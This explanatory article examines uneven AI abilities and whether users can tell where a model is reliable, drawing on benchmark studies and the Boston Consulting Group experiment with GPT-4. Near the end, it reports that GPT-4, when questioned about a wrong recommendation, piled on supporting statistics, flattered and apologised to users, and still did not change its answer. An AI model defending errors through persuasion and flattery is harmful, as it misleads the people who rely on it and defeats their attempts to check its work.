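# Uneven AI Abilities and Whether Non-Experts Can Tell Where an AI Is Reliable

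## What uneven ability means and why a user needs to know where it fails

An AI system has a jagged capability profile when it does well on some tasks and badly on others that people judge equally hard. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have such profiles, and simple practical questions can reveal them. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested ten models on 100 short everyday dilemmas. Some depended on whether a method could do the job at all, such as carrying a sofa on foot. Others depended on whether an object had to be at the destination. In the best-known example, a person who wants a clean car has to drive to a car wash 50 metres away, because the car must be there. GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, chose correctly in every trial on the sofa type of question but in only 47% of trials on the car-wash type, about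 the rate expected from guessing between the two options offered.

People find neither type hard. Researchers usually measure human difficulty, how hard a task is for people, by the share who get it wrong, and here the human raters chose the expected option about 96% of the time across all the dilemmas. Li and colleagues kept a dilemma only if at least four of five raters agreed on it, which makes that figure slightly high but also means that no question in the set was hard for people. The weak spot was also specific to the model, since Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, made no mistakes on either type.

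### Accuracy at a task and accuracy on average

An AI's local reliability, a(x), is the chance that it gets task x right, where x includes the task's exact wording. Its average accuracy is the sum of p(x)·a(x) over all tasks, where p(x) is task x's share of the workload. The average therefore depends on both the AI and the mix of tasks, and whoever builds a test chooses that mix.

A model's score can depend heavily on the mix of questions in the test. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,145 everyday questions with an impossible premise, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in 54.8% of them and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%. Wu and colleagues rewrote the questions until a strong model failed on them, and they warn that the set exposes weaknesses and does not estimate everyday failure rates. A high score can also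 mislead, by overstating what a model can do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for its employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of general capability.

The economist Joshua Gans builds on this distinction in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). In his model, a user cares about the AI's reliability at the task she faces, but she cannot observe it. He compares the AI's knowledge to a bridge whose pylons stand alternately 2 and 8 metres apart, with planks that sag more on the longer spans. An engineer who averages the gaps gets 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average gap under her feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the largest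 average gap she can safely accept is 6 metres, she would wrongly judge the bridge safe by relying on the engineer's figure.

The size of that effect depends on the assumption that tasks are spread evenly across the range of possible questions. A user whose questions cluster where the AI knows most would get better answers than the average suggests. Either way, she cannot tell from the average how reliable the AI is on the particular question she is asking.

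### What it is worth to rely selectively

Delegation is the decision to give a task to an AI instead of doing it oneself or giving it to another person. Suppose a user faces two kinds of question in equal numbers. The AI is right on 95% of kind A and 40% of kind B, and the user, working alone, is right on 70% of both. When she delegates, she adopts the AI's answer.

| What she does | Right on kind A | Right on kind B | Right overall |
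|---|---|---|---|
| Always relies on the AI | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
| Never relies on it | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Relies on it for A only | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Relies on it for B only | 70% | 40% | 55% |

A user who averages 70% on her own would do worse if she used an AI that averages 67.5% for everything. But if she rejected the AI because of those averages, she would forgo the 12.5 percentage points she could gain by using it only for the tasks it does better than she does.

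To see what the gain depends on, let r(A) and r(B) be the share of each kind that she delegates. Every question of kind A that she hands over raises her chance of being right by 25 points, every question of kind B lowers it by 30, and each kind is half the work. Her overall accuracy is therefore

0.70 + 0.125·r(A) − 0.15·r(B).

If she cannot tell the two kinds apart, she delegates the same share r of each, and the expression simplifies to 0.70 − 0.025·r. So she cannot get above 70%, however much she trusts the AI overall.

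Overreliance means using an AI's answer when one should not, which here is any r(B) above zero. Underreliance means rejecting an answer one should use, which is any r(A) below one. A person can do both, and a blanket warning to be careful reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. If such a warning persuaded a user who had relied on every answer to rely on a random half, her accuracy would rise only from 67.5% to 68.75%.

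Sorting can help even when it is imperfect. If she recognises each kind of question correctly with probability t, and delegates whatever she takes for kind A, her accuracy is 0.55 + 0.275·t. That beats working alone once t passes about 55%, and at 75% she gets 75.6% of her questions right. Below 50%, she sorts worse than chance. At 40%, she gets 66% right, less than if she had always relied on the AI or never used it. A user who is confident but wrong about where the AI is good can therefore do worse than one who has no idea.

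People use AI to save time as well as to get accurate answers, and some errors do little harm. Gans allows for this by setting the value of using the AI for task x at 1 − σ²(x)/q and the value of not using it at zero. Here σ²(x) is the expected squared error of the answer, and q is large when the stakes are low or the answer is easy to check. Using the AI is therefore worthwhile wherever σ²(x) is below q. A user who cannot see σ²(x) can only compare q with an average error. Gans shows that even when this comparison rightly leads her to reject the tool, she may still benefit from it once she can see which answers are reliable enough to use.

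The reliability frontier is the boundary between tasks where relying on an AI helps and tasks where it hurts. (The term is unrelated to "frontier model", which means one of the most advanced models.) Kind A is inside the frontier and kind B is outside it. The frontier differs from person to person because it depends on how well the user would have done without the AI. For a specialist who is right 98% of the time, even kind A is outside the frontier if she adopts the AI's answers without reading them.

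### Why the non-expert has the hardest case

A non-expert, or novice, is a user who lacks the subject knowledge to judge an answer by its content. She can lose by relying on the AI where it is weak, because she could usually ask a pharmacist or a lawyer, or put the matter off, instead of guessing. On kind B, the AI's 40% is better than the 30% she might get right by herself, but much worse than the 90% a professional might get right.

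The car-wash mistake is harmless because every adult knows enough about car washes to notice it. Li and colleagues point out that the same structure turns up in ordinary advice, such as a recommendation for a nearby pharmacy that cannot fill the prescription or a cheap copy shop that cannot certify a document. Someone who has never needed a certified copy sees nothing odd when her assistant sends her to the copy shop. She also could not have known beforehand that her question was risky, because recognizing an unstated requirement takes some knowledge of the subject. Since she can neither check the answer nor tell which kind of question she has asked, r(A) equals r(B) for her in the example above.

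The user can still look for signs that do not depend on the content. One is how hard the question seems, but this does not predict success when an AI's abilities are jagged. Another is how sure the answer sounds. This helps only if the AI has good calibration, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, or if it practises abstention, meaning that it declines to answer when it does not know. Gans describes the usual pattern as a correct answer to one prompt and a confidently wrong answer to a neighbouring one. She can also go by how the AI did last time, but then she needs a rule for carrying a belief from one question to another. That rule is her human generalization function, and experiments are needed to find out whether it suits an AI.

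Expertise helps but does not guarantee safety. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026) found that management consultants working in their own field relied too much on GPT-4, and got a task beyond the model's abilities right less often than consultants without it.

### Where the terms come from

The word "jagged" also comes from that study, which circulated as a working paper in September 2023 and described a "jagged technological frontier". Ethan Mollick, a co-author, explained the idea in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, by comparing the frontier to an invisible fortress wall that juts out in some places and folds back in others. Two tasks can be equally far from the centre of the fortress but on different sides of the wall. His examples were a sonnet, which the GPT-4 of that time wrote well, and a poem of exactly 50 words, which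 it kept making the wrong length.

On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted about "jagged intelligence", a term he said he had come up with. He wrote that models could solve complex mathematical problems, yet one had just answered wrongly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reproduces the exchange that followed, in which Mollick replied within minutes with a link to the working paper and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. In June 2025 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, offered "artificial jagged intelligence" as a name for the current phase of AI. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he is unsure who said it first and suggests Karpathy. "Jagged" was still in use several generations of models later, in November 2026, when *Fable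 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Mollick was calling Anthropic's newest public model "almost" AGI (artificial general intelligence), or "jagged AGI".

The phrases do not mean quite the same thing. Karpathy and Pichai described the AI by itself, while Dell'Acqua and colleagues described people working with one and drew their line where its assistance stops helping and starts to harm. An AI's abilities can be very uneven without causing harm, provided its users know where it is strong and where it is weak.

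### Four views of the user's position

People disagree about whether users can know where an AI will fail. One view is that they can't, because nothing they can observe beforehand separates the questions it will answer reliably from those it won't. Gans says in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) that "we don't always know where the gaps are". A second view is that users form the wrong expectations through human projection, which means expecting the features that predict human success to predict AI success too. This might mislead them because, as Karpathy wrote, knowledge and problem-solving ability tend to rise together in people, unlike in AI. A third view, from Mollick's newsletter, is that anyone who uses AI enough at work will start to learn where its limits are. The fourth is that better models will remove the problem. The economist Alex Imas told Metz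 that "the valleys in the technology are closing".

These views differ on questions of fact. If the visible features of a question don't help predict a(x), practice can't help much. If they do and people misread them, training could help a good deal. Much then depends on ground-truth feedback, which means learning whether an answer was correct after relying on it or rejecting it. Someone who walks to the car wash finds out on arrival. The person with the uncertified copy finds out when an office rejects it, perhaps weeks later, and many users of slightly wrong advice never find out. It also matters how long the lessons stay accurate, since, as Metz observes, the technology tends to change just when people have come to understand it well.

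Better models could make it less important for a user to know where an AI fails. If kind B fell from half of her questions to a fifth, she would get 84% right by always relying on the AI and 90% by choosing perfectly when to rely on it, so sorting her questions would add 6 points instead of 15. Models have improved on car-wash questions. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) recounts that when the puzzle first circulated in February 2026, Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all gave the answer "walk". By July, two of the ten models that Li and colleagues tested had a perfect score on questions of that type, though the puzzle's fame may have inflated the results.

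But a model that no longer fails on one kind of question can still fail on a close variant. Li and colleagues also asked each question with a small edit that removed the hidden requirement, such as replacing the couch with a lamp, which anyone can carry. Claude Opus 4.6 had answered every original question correctly, but in 18% of the edited trials it still chose the option suited to the original version, compared with 10% for the human raters. A user who had seen only its correct answers to the originals would have had no reason to expect these errors.

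## How accuracy changes between tasks that look alike

Replacing "couch" with "lamp" in a question changes only one word, but it also changes the right answer. Other researchers have made milder edits, many of which leave the task's requirements unchanged, and counted how often a model that succeeds on one version fails on another.

### Small changes to the same request

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with IFEval, a set of 541 requests with requirements that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words. They used a language model to write nine "cousin prompts" for each request. Three only rephrase the request, and three add a harmless, unscored instruction. The last three either change a detail, so that "at least 400 words" becomes "around 450 words", or apply the same requirement to a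 different task. An automatic checker with access to the grading code then removed any cousins that looked faulty.

The reliable@10 score gives credit for a request only if the model satisfies the original and all nine of its close variants.

| Model | Accuracy on the originals | Reliable@10 | Relative fall | Reliable@10 if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% | 66% |
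| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% | 0.4% |

GPT-5 failed at least one of the nine variants for about 18% of the requests it had satisfied in their original form. For Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, the figure was about 62%. Rephrasing caused the fewest failures. GPT-5 failed at least one of the three rephrased versions for about 6% of the requests it had originally satisfied, and at least one of the three versions with an extra instruction for about 10%.

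Some drop is inevitable, because ten attempts offer more chances to fail than one. The last column of the table shows what the score would be if each version had the same chance of success as the original, independently of the others. All four models score higher than that, so their failures must be concentrated in certain requests, while they tend to handle every version of others. One success is therefore evidence, though not a guarantee, that a model will handle close variants, at least with a strong model. Users cannot tell from the wording which requests are fragile. In a preliminary test, Dong and colleagues varied only the word limit, in steps of ten, and found that changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made Qwen3 8B fail many requests.

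These results cover only format, so an answer of the right length could still be nonsense. GPT-5 was the strongest model in the study, and OpenAI has since replaced it several times.

### Errors on simple questions

When a model scores 95% on an old benchmark (a standard set of test questions), the other 5% may be the model's mistakes or flaws in the questions or answer key. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two. They gave several leading models questions from fifteen benchmarks that researchers regarded as nearly solved, and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong answer keys and deleted questions that were ambiguous or contradictory, such as one that described ten cattle stalls and then referred to "the twenty stalls". They called the cleaned sets "platinum"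 benchmarks, on which a reliable model should score 100%.

After 26 of the 300 questions were removed from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the average number of apparent errors per model fell from 10.1 to 5.2. The errors that remained were real. OpenAI's o1, the best model overall, still missed 2 of the other 274 problems, and 5 of 195 questions about what a pronoun refers to. Most models misread a sentence about someone who regrets stirring coffee with a pen because "it got full of ink", taking "it" to mean the pen rather than the coffee.

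Some of the errors followed patterns that users would be unlikely to guess. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes solved a division problem correctly, got a whole number, and then rounded it up anyway, answering 738 when a school needed 737 buses. It did this more often when the correct answer had few divisors, and 20% of the time when that answer was prime. When asked which of two events happened second, three other models named the first event more than 85% of the time, while some competing models had no trouble with the question.

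Those models date from January 2025 or earlier, but similar findings exist for later ones. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to give only the answers, without using tools. It correctly multiplied every pair of whole numbers up to 126, but gave 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. It also classified a string of eleven brackets as balanced, which is impossible with an odd number. A calculator would have prevented the multiplication error, but the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering also often made mistakes on brackets.

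Sato proposes measuring a model's "zero-error horizon", the largest problem size up to which it makes no mistakes. This resembles the rule a layperson needs, such as trusting the model with multiplication up to 126 and no further. But the horizon depends on the prompt's wording. Qwen2.5 3B, a small model, had a horizon of 15 with one prompt and 12 with another that asked for the same thing. Finding the horizon also requires testing every problem of each size, and most everyday questions have no size to measure.

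A model that counts a short list correctly may fail on a longer one. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items and asked how many there were. Half the measured limits were 50 items or fewer, and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 counted almost perfectly up to 317 and then failed within a narrow range of lengths, so someone who had watched it count 100 items and then 200 would have had no warning. Formatting also mattered. One leading model could count the letter "a" up to 89 times when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did. The choice of model mattered more, accounting for 77% of the variation in a comparison of 16 models and 11 formats, while the format accounted for 6%.

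Gaps between people and models are wider on tasks with images. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 visual puzzles of 17 kinds, many of which involve counting shapes or tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. GPT-5.5 counted regions correctly in two of five pictures and counted connected components correctly in none of five, though with so few pictures the difference could be luck. The six models tested succeeded on largely different puzzles, so a user who has learned one model's strengths can't assume she knows another's.

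### Uneven coverage in the training data

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text, so its skill depends on which cases the text contains. Bhatia (2026) demonstrates this in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* with a model he trained from scratch on the 15 puzzle. In this puzzle, a player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order.

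Bhatia invented a language of 17 symbols: one for each of the 15 tiles, one for the empty square, and a full stop. The first 16 symbols of a sentence describe the starting board. Each later symbol names the tile that slides into the empty square, and the full stop marks a solved puzzle. Bhatia generated a million random boards, solved each with a conventional algorithm that he calls the teacher, and wrote out the solutions as sentences. He then trained a GPT, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, only on these sentences, so its prediction of the next symbol serves as its next move.

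Bhatia tested it on 3,000 boards it had never seen. It played exactly the teacher's moves on 2,996 of them, solved two of the other four by a different route, and failed on two. It could not have done this by memorising boards, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

Then he gave it a board one move from being solved. The network made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that was stuck. He also gave it a board already solved, where it only had to produce a full stop, and it failed in the same way. It assigned its opening mistakes a probability of more than 97%.

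The random draw explains these failures. Most random boards need at least 30 moves, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million draws would probably include none. Nearly solved boards did appear constantly in training, because every solution passes through one just before the end, and the network almost always made the right final move there. But they had not appeared at the beginning of a sentence, where the network failed even though the tile positions and the correct move were the same.

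The rule "expect errors on whatever was rare in training" describes Bhatia's network well, but a user can apply it only if they know how he sampled the boards. Someone who saw only the boards would guess that the network was least likely to fail on the nearly solved one. A person using a commercial chatbot knows even less about its training text.

Rarity also seems to predict accuracy less well as models grow. Sato compared Qwen2.5 models' accuracy at multiplication with frequency statistics from a large collection of web text. The correlation was 0.27 for the smallest model and 0.04 for the largest, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. He takes this as a sign that large models calculate the answers, while small ones recall them. Dong and colleagues tried a related measure, how predictable the words of a prompt are to the model. For the two models they examined, it was about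 as good as a coin toss at identifying which requests the model would satisfy.

### Training on tasks that a program can mark

After learning from text, models practise through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and the training makes whatever led to good marks more likely. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says that the model must be able to start afresh and make many attempts, and that an automatic process must reward the good ones. Mathematics and programming meet all three conditions.

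In his review of the year, which a blog reposted as *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), Karpathy wrote that models "spike" in ability near such tasks. In another post, according to a copy on MarketNews, he wrote that they lag behind in creative and strategic work and in tasks that combine knowledge of the world with context and common sense. For this kind of work, a model has to rely on imitation or on whatever carries over from practice on other tasks.

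*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) puts a similar idea into mathematical form. It treats training as a limited amount of pressure on a model's internal settings, divided unequally among its abilities. Abilities that share internal machinery can help or hinder one another, which affects how hard they are to even out. On this account, unevenness is a normal product of training, and developers could shift it by changing what the training rewards. The argument is theoretical and doesn't give users a way to tell which abilities received more of the pressure.

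Karpathy's account suggests that anyone can estimate how reliable an AI is on a task by asking whether a computer could mark the answer. This works fairly well for comparing whole fields, since the strongest models of 2026 have made their most striking advances in mathematics and code, but much less well for comparing similar questions. A program can instantly check a multiplication, a count or a row of brackets, yet these are the tasks on which Sato, and separately Dai and Fan, found errors. A program could also mark the car-wash question, which has two options and one right answer.

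He later added a second factor, how much effort has gone into training on a particular kind of task, which he calls "training attention" in a copy of his notes on MarketNews. This can explain the exceptions, because a model may get little practice on a task even when its answers are easy to check. But it also means that a layperson can't rely only on whether an answer is checkable, because she can't tell whether a laboratory chose to train on questions like hers.

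### The gap between training and real work

Practice helps only if the practice tasks resemble the real ones. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) borrows the robotics concept of the "sim-to-real gap", the difference between a simulation and the world it represents. The company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and the real robot then walked without any adjustment. Hammering is harder to teach this way because a hammer shifts in the robot's hand, while the floor stays still as it walks. A simulation that gets the friction slightly wrong can teach a grip that fails on a real hammer.

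Lee argues that office work has the same problem even though it happens on computers. A programming language has exact rules, so code that runs in training will run elsewhere. In mathematics, the Lean system can check proofs automatically, and mathematicians are likely to accept a proof that passes. But almost every profession involves dealing with other people, and nobody can simulate a client or a colleague accurately enough for a model to practise on. Lee therefore expects slower progress in most professions than in programming. He infers this from where progress has been fast and slow, and does not measure the gap itself.

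A layperson can apply his argument more easily than arguments about training data. She can ask whether success depends on how somebody will react. If she wants help with a letter to her landlord, she can expect competent prose but should be more doubtful about a prediction that the landlord will give in. This question helps her divide a job into safer and riskier parts, but it won't help her distinguish between two questions of the same type, such as two sums or two points of law, where neither answer depends on anyone's reaction.

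### Mistakes in the intermediate steps

Many questions require a model to work out an intermediate result before it can answer, and a fault in that step can cause errors that look random from outside. Researchers can rarely observe this in a large model because they don't know which steps it needs. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) therefore built a task in which he knew every step and trained small networks on it.

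In his game, each board places four weights in five slots. Only the total weight in slot one matters. The board is low if that total is 12 units or less, high if it is 24 or more, and neutral otherwise. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the next board has a one-half chance of being low and a one-quarter chance of being high. When it is on, those chances are reversed. The network receives a sequence of boards and has to give the probabilities for the next one. It needs the slot-one total to do this well, but it isn't told which total matters.

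The networks were nearly perfect on ordinary sequences, with an average error less than one-thirtieth of the limit Tsiokos had set. On sequences he constructed to test the rules, their worst predictions were off by about 0.25, the error a network would make if it had the switch in the wrong position. He then trained three more networks and checked them on all 24,435 possible boards. They misread 58, 328 and 87 boards, and more than 90% of these errors were on boards with slot-one totals close to 12 or 24, where the category changes. Only about 4% of all boards are that close to a cutoff.

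The networks did not simply lack the information. In the first group, a simple classifier that Tsiokos applied to their internal values could recover the slot-one total for 97–98% of boards. He found several ways in which such a quantity can fail to do its job:

- It may not reach the prediction. Some networks also learned to report the totals, and on hundreds of boards they reported a total in the right category but still made a prediction that fitted the wrong one. When Tsiokos fed the reported totals into the prediction, misreadings fell by a factor of between 1.3 and 17.
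- Its form may be hard to use. Networks that received the exact totals as separate signals, one for each possible value, misread at most 2 boards. Networks that received the same totals as plain numbers misread between 10 and 317.
- Further training may destroy it. Tsiokos took networks that computed every total correctly and trained them on the prediction alone. After a single update, they got all five totals right on no more than 13 of 128 test boards.

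The networks in each of these comparisons trained on the same data, so gaps in that data can't fully explain jagged profiles. Extra training on boards near the cutoffs did not reliably fix the misreadings. Tsiokos could not explain 19 of the 42 bad sequences he examined closely. His networks are also tiny, with about 40,000 adjustable values, and he ran each version only three times.

Larger models show some sign of the same thing. Dai and Fan looked inside six models with between 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. When the input was too long for a model to count correctly, its early layers still carried a signal that rose with the true number of items, but its later layers no longer turned that signal into a correct answer.

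If large models also tend to fail near cutoffs, which nobody has yet shown, users would have reason to be wary of answers about borderline cases. For example, a woman who asks whether her income qualifies her for a benefit would have reason to trust the answer less if she is just under the limit. But she would need to know roughly where the limit is, and non-experts often ask because they don't know the limit.

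## The view that users cannot see the limit

If neither a question's wording nor general facts about training show whether an AI will answer correctly, users may have no way to know the AI's limits beforehand. The best evidence for this view comes from an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), in which people who were good at a task did it worse with GPT-4's help.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which reports the experiment, gives several reasons to expect such a result. Language models acquire abilities that nobody deliberately built in, and these change quickly. Their wrong answers are often as believable as their right ones. Developers give no guidance on how best to use the models, so people learn by trial and error and by swapping tips online.

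### How the experiment worked

The experiment ran in May and June 2023, when GPT-4 was the most capable model available. The 758 participants made up about 7% of BCG's consultants below management level. BCG hires roughly 1% of applicants, so the participants were a highly selected group.

The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to one of two arms. In one, 385 people developed a new product, and in the other, 373 advised a company on its brands. Everyone first did a similar task without AI, which let the researchers account for differences in skill. For this first task, people in the product arm invented a drink, and those in the brand arm decided which of a company's sales channels deserved the most attention.

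Participants in each arm were then randomly assigned to one of three conditions. One group worked without AI. Another had access to GPT-4 through a BCG platform that resembled ChatGPT and recorded every exchange. The third had access to GPT-4 and also received an overview of how to write good prompts, with videos and worked examples.

The participants had an incentive to do well. Everyone who made an honest effort earned a credit that counted towards their annual bonus, except the bottom 5%. BCG also told supervisors which participants had finished in the top 20%.

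### Gains on the product tasks

In the product arm, consultants had 90 minutes for 18 tasks that took a new shoe from first idea to market launch. The tasks included proposing at least ten ideas, dividing the footwear market into segments, and writing a press release and a memo to inspire employees. The researchers had tested the tasks beforehand to confirm that GPT-4 could produce good work from simple prompts.

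GPT-4 helped on every task. People without it completed 82% of the tasks on average, compared with 91% for those who had it and 93% for those who also had the overview. Graders who did not know which answers involved AI scored the group without it 4.4 out of 10 on average, the group with GPT-4 5.7, and the group with the overview 5.9. Averaged together, the two AI groups scored about 32% higher than the group without AI. (The 2023 working paper reported an improvement of more than 40%, but it used two graders for each answer and the published version uses three.) AI users also reached the last task about 25% sooner. Specialists in shoe design who regraded the answers found a slightly larger improvement.

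Consultants who had scored in the lower half on the opening task improved by 31%, compared with 11% for those in the upper half, according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

### The brand case

In the brand arm, consultants advised the chief executive of Kleding, a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children, on which brand to invest in to increase revenue. Each consultant had up to an hour to write him a note of 500 to 750 words that chose a brand, justified the choice and suggested ways to improve the brand.

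The consultants had a spreadsheet of each brand's finances and notes from interviews with company insiders. A careful reader of the interviews would find details that changed what the figures meant and pointed to a different brand, though the spreadsheet appeared sufficient on its own. GPT-4's first answer missed these details even when the user had pasted in all the material, including the interviews. A consultant couldn't prevent this mistake just by giving GPT-4 all the information.

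The case has a right answer, so BCG consultants could mark each recommendation as correct or incorrect. Other consultants and a group of business students graded how coherent and persuasive each note was, without being told which brand was right.

| Condition | People | Chose the right brand | Average time | Coherence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes | 5.9 |
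| GPT-4 | 119 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and overview | 125 | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes | 7.3 |

Consultants with GPT-4 alone were right 13.9 percentage points less often than those without AI, and consultants who also had the overview were right 24.5 points less often. For all AI users together, the gap was 19 points. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) reports it as 23%, which is the same gap as a share of the control group's score. Each group had only about 120 people, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 3.5 to 24 points for GPT-4 alone and from 14 to 35 points with the overview, but neither includes zero.

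AI users finished about 7 minutes sooner without the overview and 11 minutes sooner with it. They also wrote more persuasive notes, even when they recommended the wrong brand. Among people who chose wrongly, those without AI averaged 5.3 for coherence, and those with GPT-4 scored between 1.4 and 1.8 points higher after adjustment for their earlier work. People who chose correctly without AI averaged 6.0. So a wrong note written with GPT-4 scored roughly a point higher than a right note written without it, though only 20 people in the control group chose wrongly, which makes this estimate uncertain. The graders judged presentation, not the choice of brand, so the scores don't show that the graders believed the wrong recommendations. But a chief executive who judged the analysis by the writing would often have picked the wrong adviser.

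### From a lower score to an unseen limit

About 85% of the consultants who worked without GPT-4 solved this case, so anyone who knew that GPT-4 would get it wrong could have ignored it and done just as well. Those who used it did worse, so some of them apparently relied on it without realising that they shouldn't. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard also blames overreliance, since the consultants understood the task, and says that professionals get no obvious signal of which side of the frontier a task is on. If consultants can't see the limit on the sort of problem their firm sets job applicants, other people seem unlikely to see it in fields they know less well.

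A simple calculation gives an idea of how many people relied on the wrong answer. Suppose that GPT-4 always picks the wrong brand, that a share s of its users adopt its choice, and that the rest do as well as the control group. The proportion of users who are right is then

0.845 × (1 − s).

To match the actual scores, s must be about 16% for the group with GPT-4 alone and 29% for the group with the overview. So most users did not simply follow GPT-4 to the wrong brand, and 65% chose the right one. The claim that users cannot see the limit is too strong for this result, although a substantial minority behaved as if they had not seen it.

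Even for that minority, the argument holds only if everyone who saw the limit would have acted on it. Someone might have doubted GPT-4's answer and used it anyway to finish sooner. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that BCG's incentives did not reward speed and that the control group used only 38 of the 60 minutes on average, so few people were likely short of time. But participants could move on as soon as they submitted their notes, which may have given them a reason to hurry through a five-hour session. They were also taking part in their employer's study of AI with their employer's AI tool, which 97.6% of those with access used at least once. The researchers acknowledge that this setting strongly encouraged people to use it. Consultants who were free to choose might not have used it.

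### What the consultants did with GPT-4

The chat records help explain how people arrived at the wrong brand. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, summarises a follow-up study that sorted the consultants by how they worked. About 27% were "self-automators", who pasted all the material into one or two prompts and accepted the result with few or no changes. Another 60% were "cyborgs", who worked with GPT-4 throughout, splitting the job into steps, questioning the output and asking for revisions. The other 14% were "centaurs", who did the analysis themselves and used GPT-4 for support. One centaur asked it how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel.

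The self-automators fit Mollick's explanation in One Useful Thing that consultants fell "asleep at the wheel". When an AI is usually good, people have little reason to stay alert. If all the self-automators had ended up with the wrong brand, careless copying could have accounted for the whole loss.

But some people who were paying attention also made mistakes. Fortune (2026) reports that cyborgs sometimes asked GPT-4 to check its own work and then believed its confident defence of an incorrect answer. Many participants told Candelon and colleagues that they found GPT-4's reasons very convincing.

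Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a closer look at 72 of the consultants, all of whom had tried to check GPT-4's output on the brand case. When they questioned its recommendation, it produced more statistics in support. If they kept pressing, it apologised, complimented them and promised to be more careful, but did not change its conclusion. This is better evidence for the view than the accuracy scores are, because these people were looking for a mistake, and questioning the AI gave them no reliable sign of one.

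The education writer Stephen Downes objects that this research used the GPT-4 of 2023, and he doubts that the case has a correct answer. Newer models may well respond differently when challenged. His doubt about the answer is harder to defend, because 109 of the 129 consultants who worked without AI chose the same brand. If they had guessed among the three brands, only about 43 would have chosen it. Their agreement shows that trained people reading the same documents tend to reach the same conclusion, though it doesn't prove that a real company would have grown faster by following their advice.

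Centaurs were right more often than either of the other groups, but that doesn't show that they could see the limit. A centaur can be right without knowing where GPT-4 fails if she does the analysis herself every time and is good at it. Centaurs also chose their own way of working, so they may have been better analysts from the start. Their caution is a disadvantage on tasks that GPT-4 does well. In the product arm, Candelon and colleagues found that every 10% by which an answer departed from GPT-4's draft was associated with a drop of about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking.

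The same researchers designed the case so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong, but they thought a user could still solve it by prompting GPT-4 to think the problem through. For someone who could do that, the case might have been inside the frontier. The limit's position would then depend on the user's method as well as the task, so nobody could locate it from the task alone.

### Why the trained group did worse

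The participants who received the overview did worse than those who did not, although one would expect them to do best. Their training lasted about 30 minutes. It explained good practice and demonstrated it on a sample task, and then participants tried it out by using GPT-4 on the sales-channel problem they had just solved. In the brand arm, the trainers also explained the pitfalls of using GPT-4 for problem-solving, showed an example of its reasoning going wrong and advised against relying on it heavily.

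The evidence that the training itself did harm is only suggestive. The two AI groups differed by 10.6 points, and if training made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance in 8 to 10% of experiments like this one. The evidence that the training did not prevent the loss is much stronger.

Candelon and colleagues suggest that it made people overconfident in their ability to use the tool. The 2023 working paper offers some indirect evidence from the product arm, where it measured how much of GPT-4's text people kept. For each answer, the researchers found the most similar reply that GPT-4 had given and calculated

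retainment = 1 − d/L,

where d is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other and L is the length of the longer text. A score of 1 means an exact copy. The most common average was about 0.87, which a person could get by changing a few words, and people with training tended to score higher still. They may have learned to improve their prompts until the replies needed no editing. Or they may have come to trust GPT-4 more and stopped using their own judgement. The researchers could not tell which.

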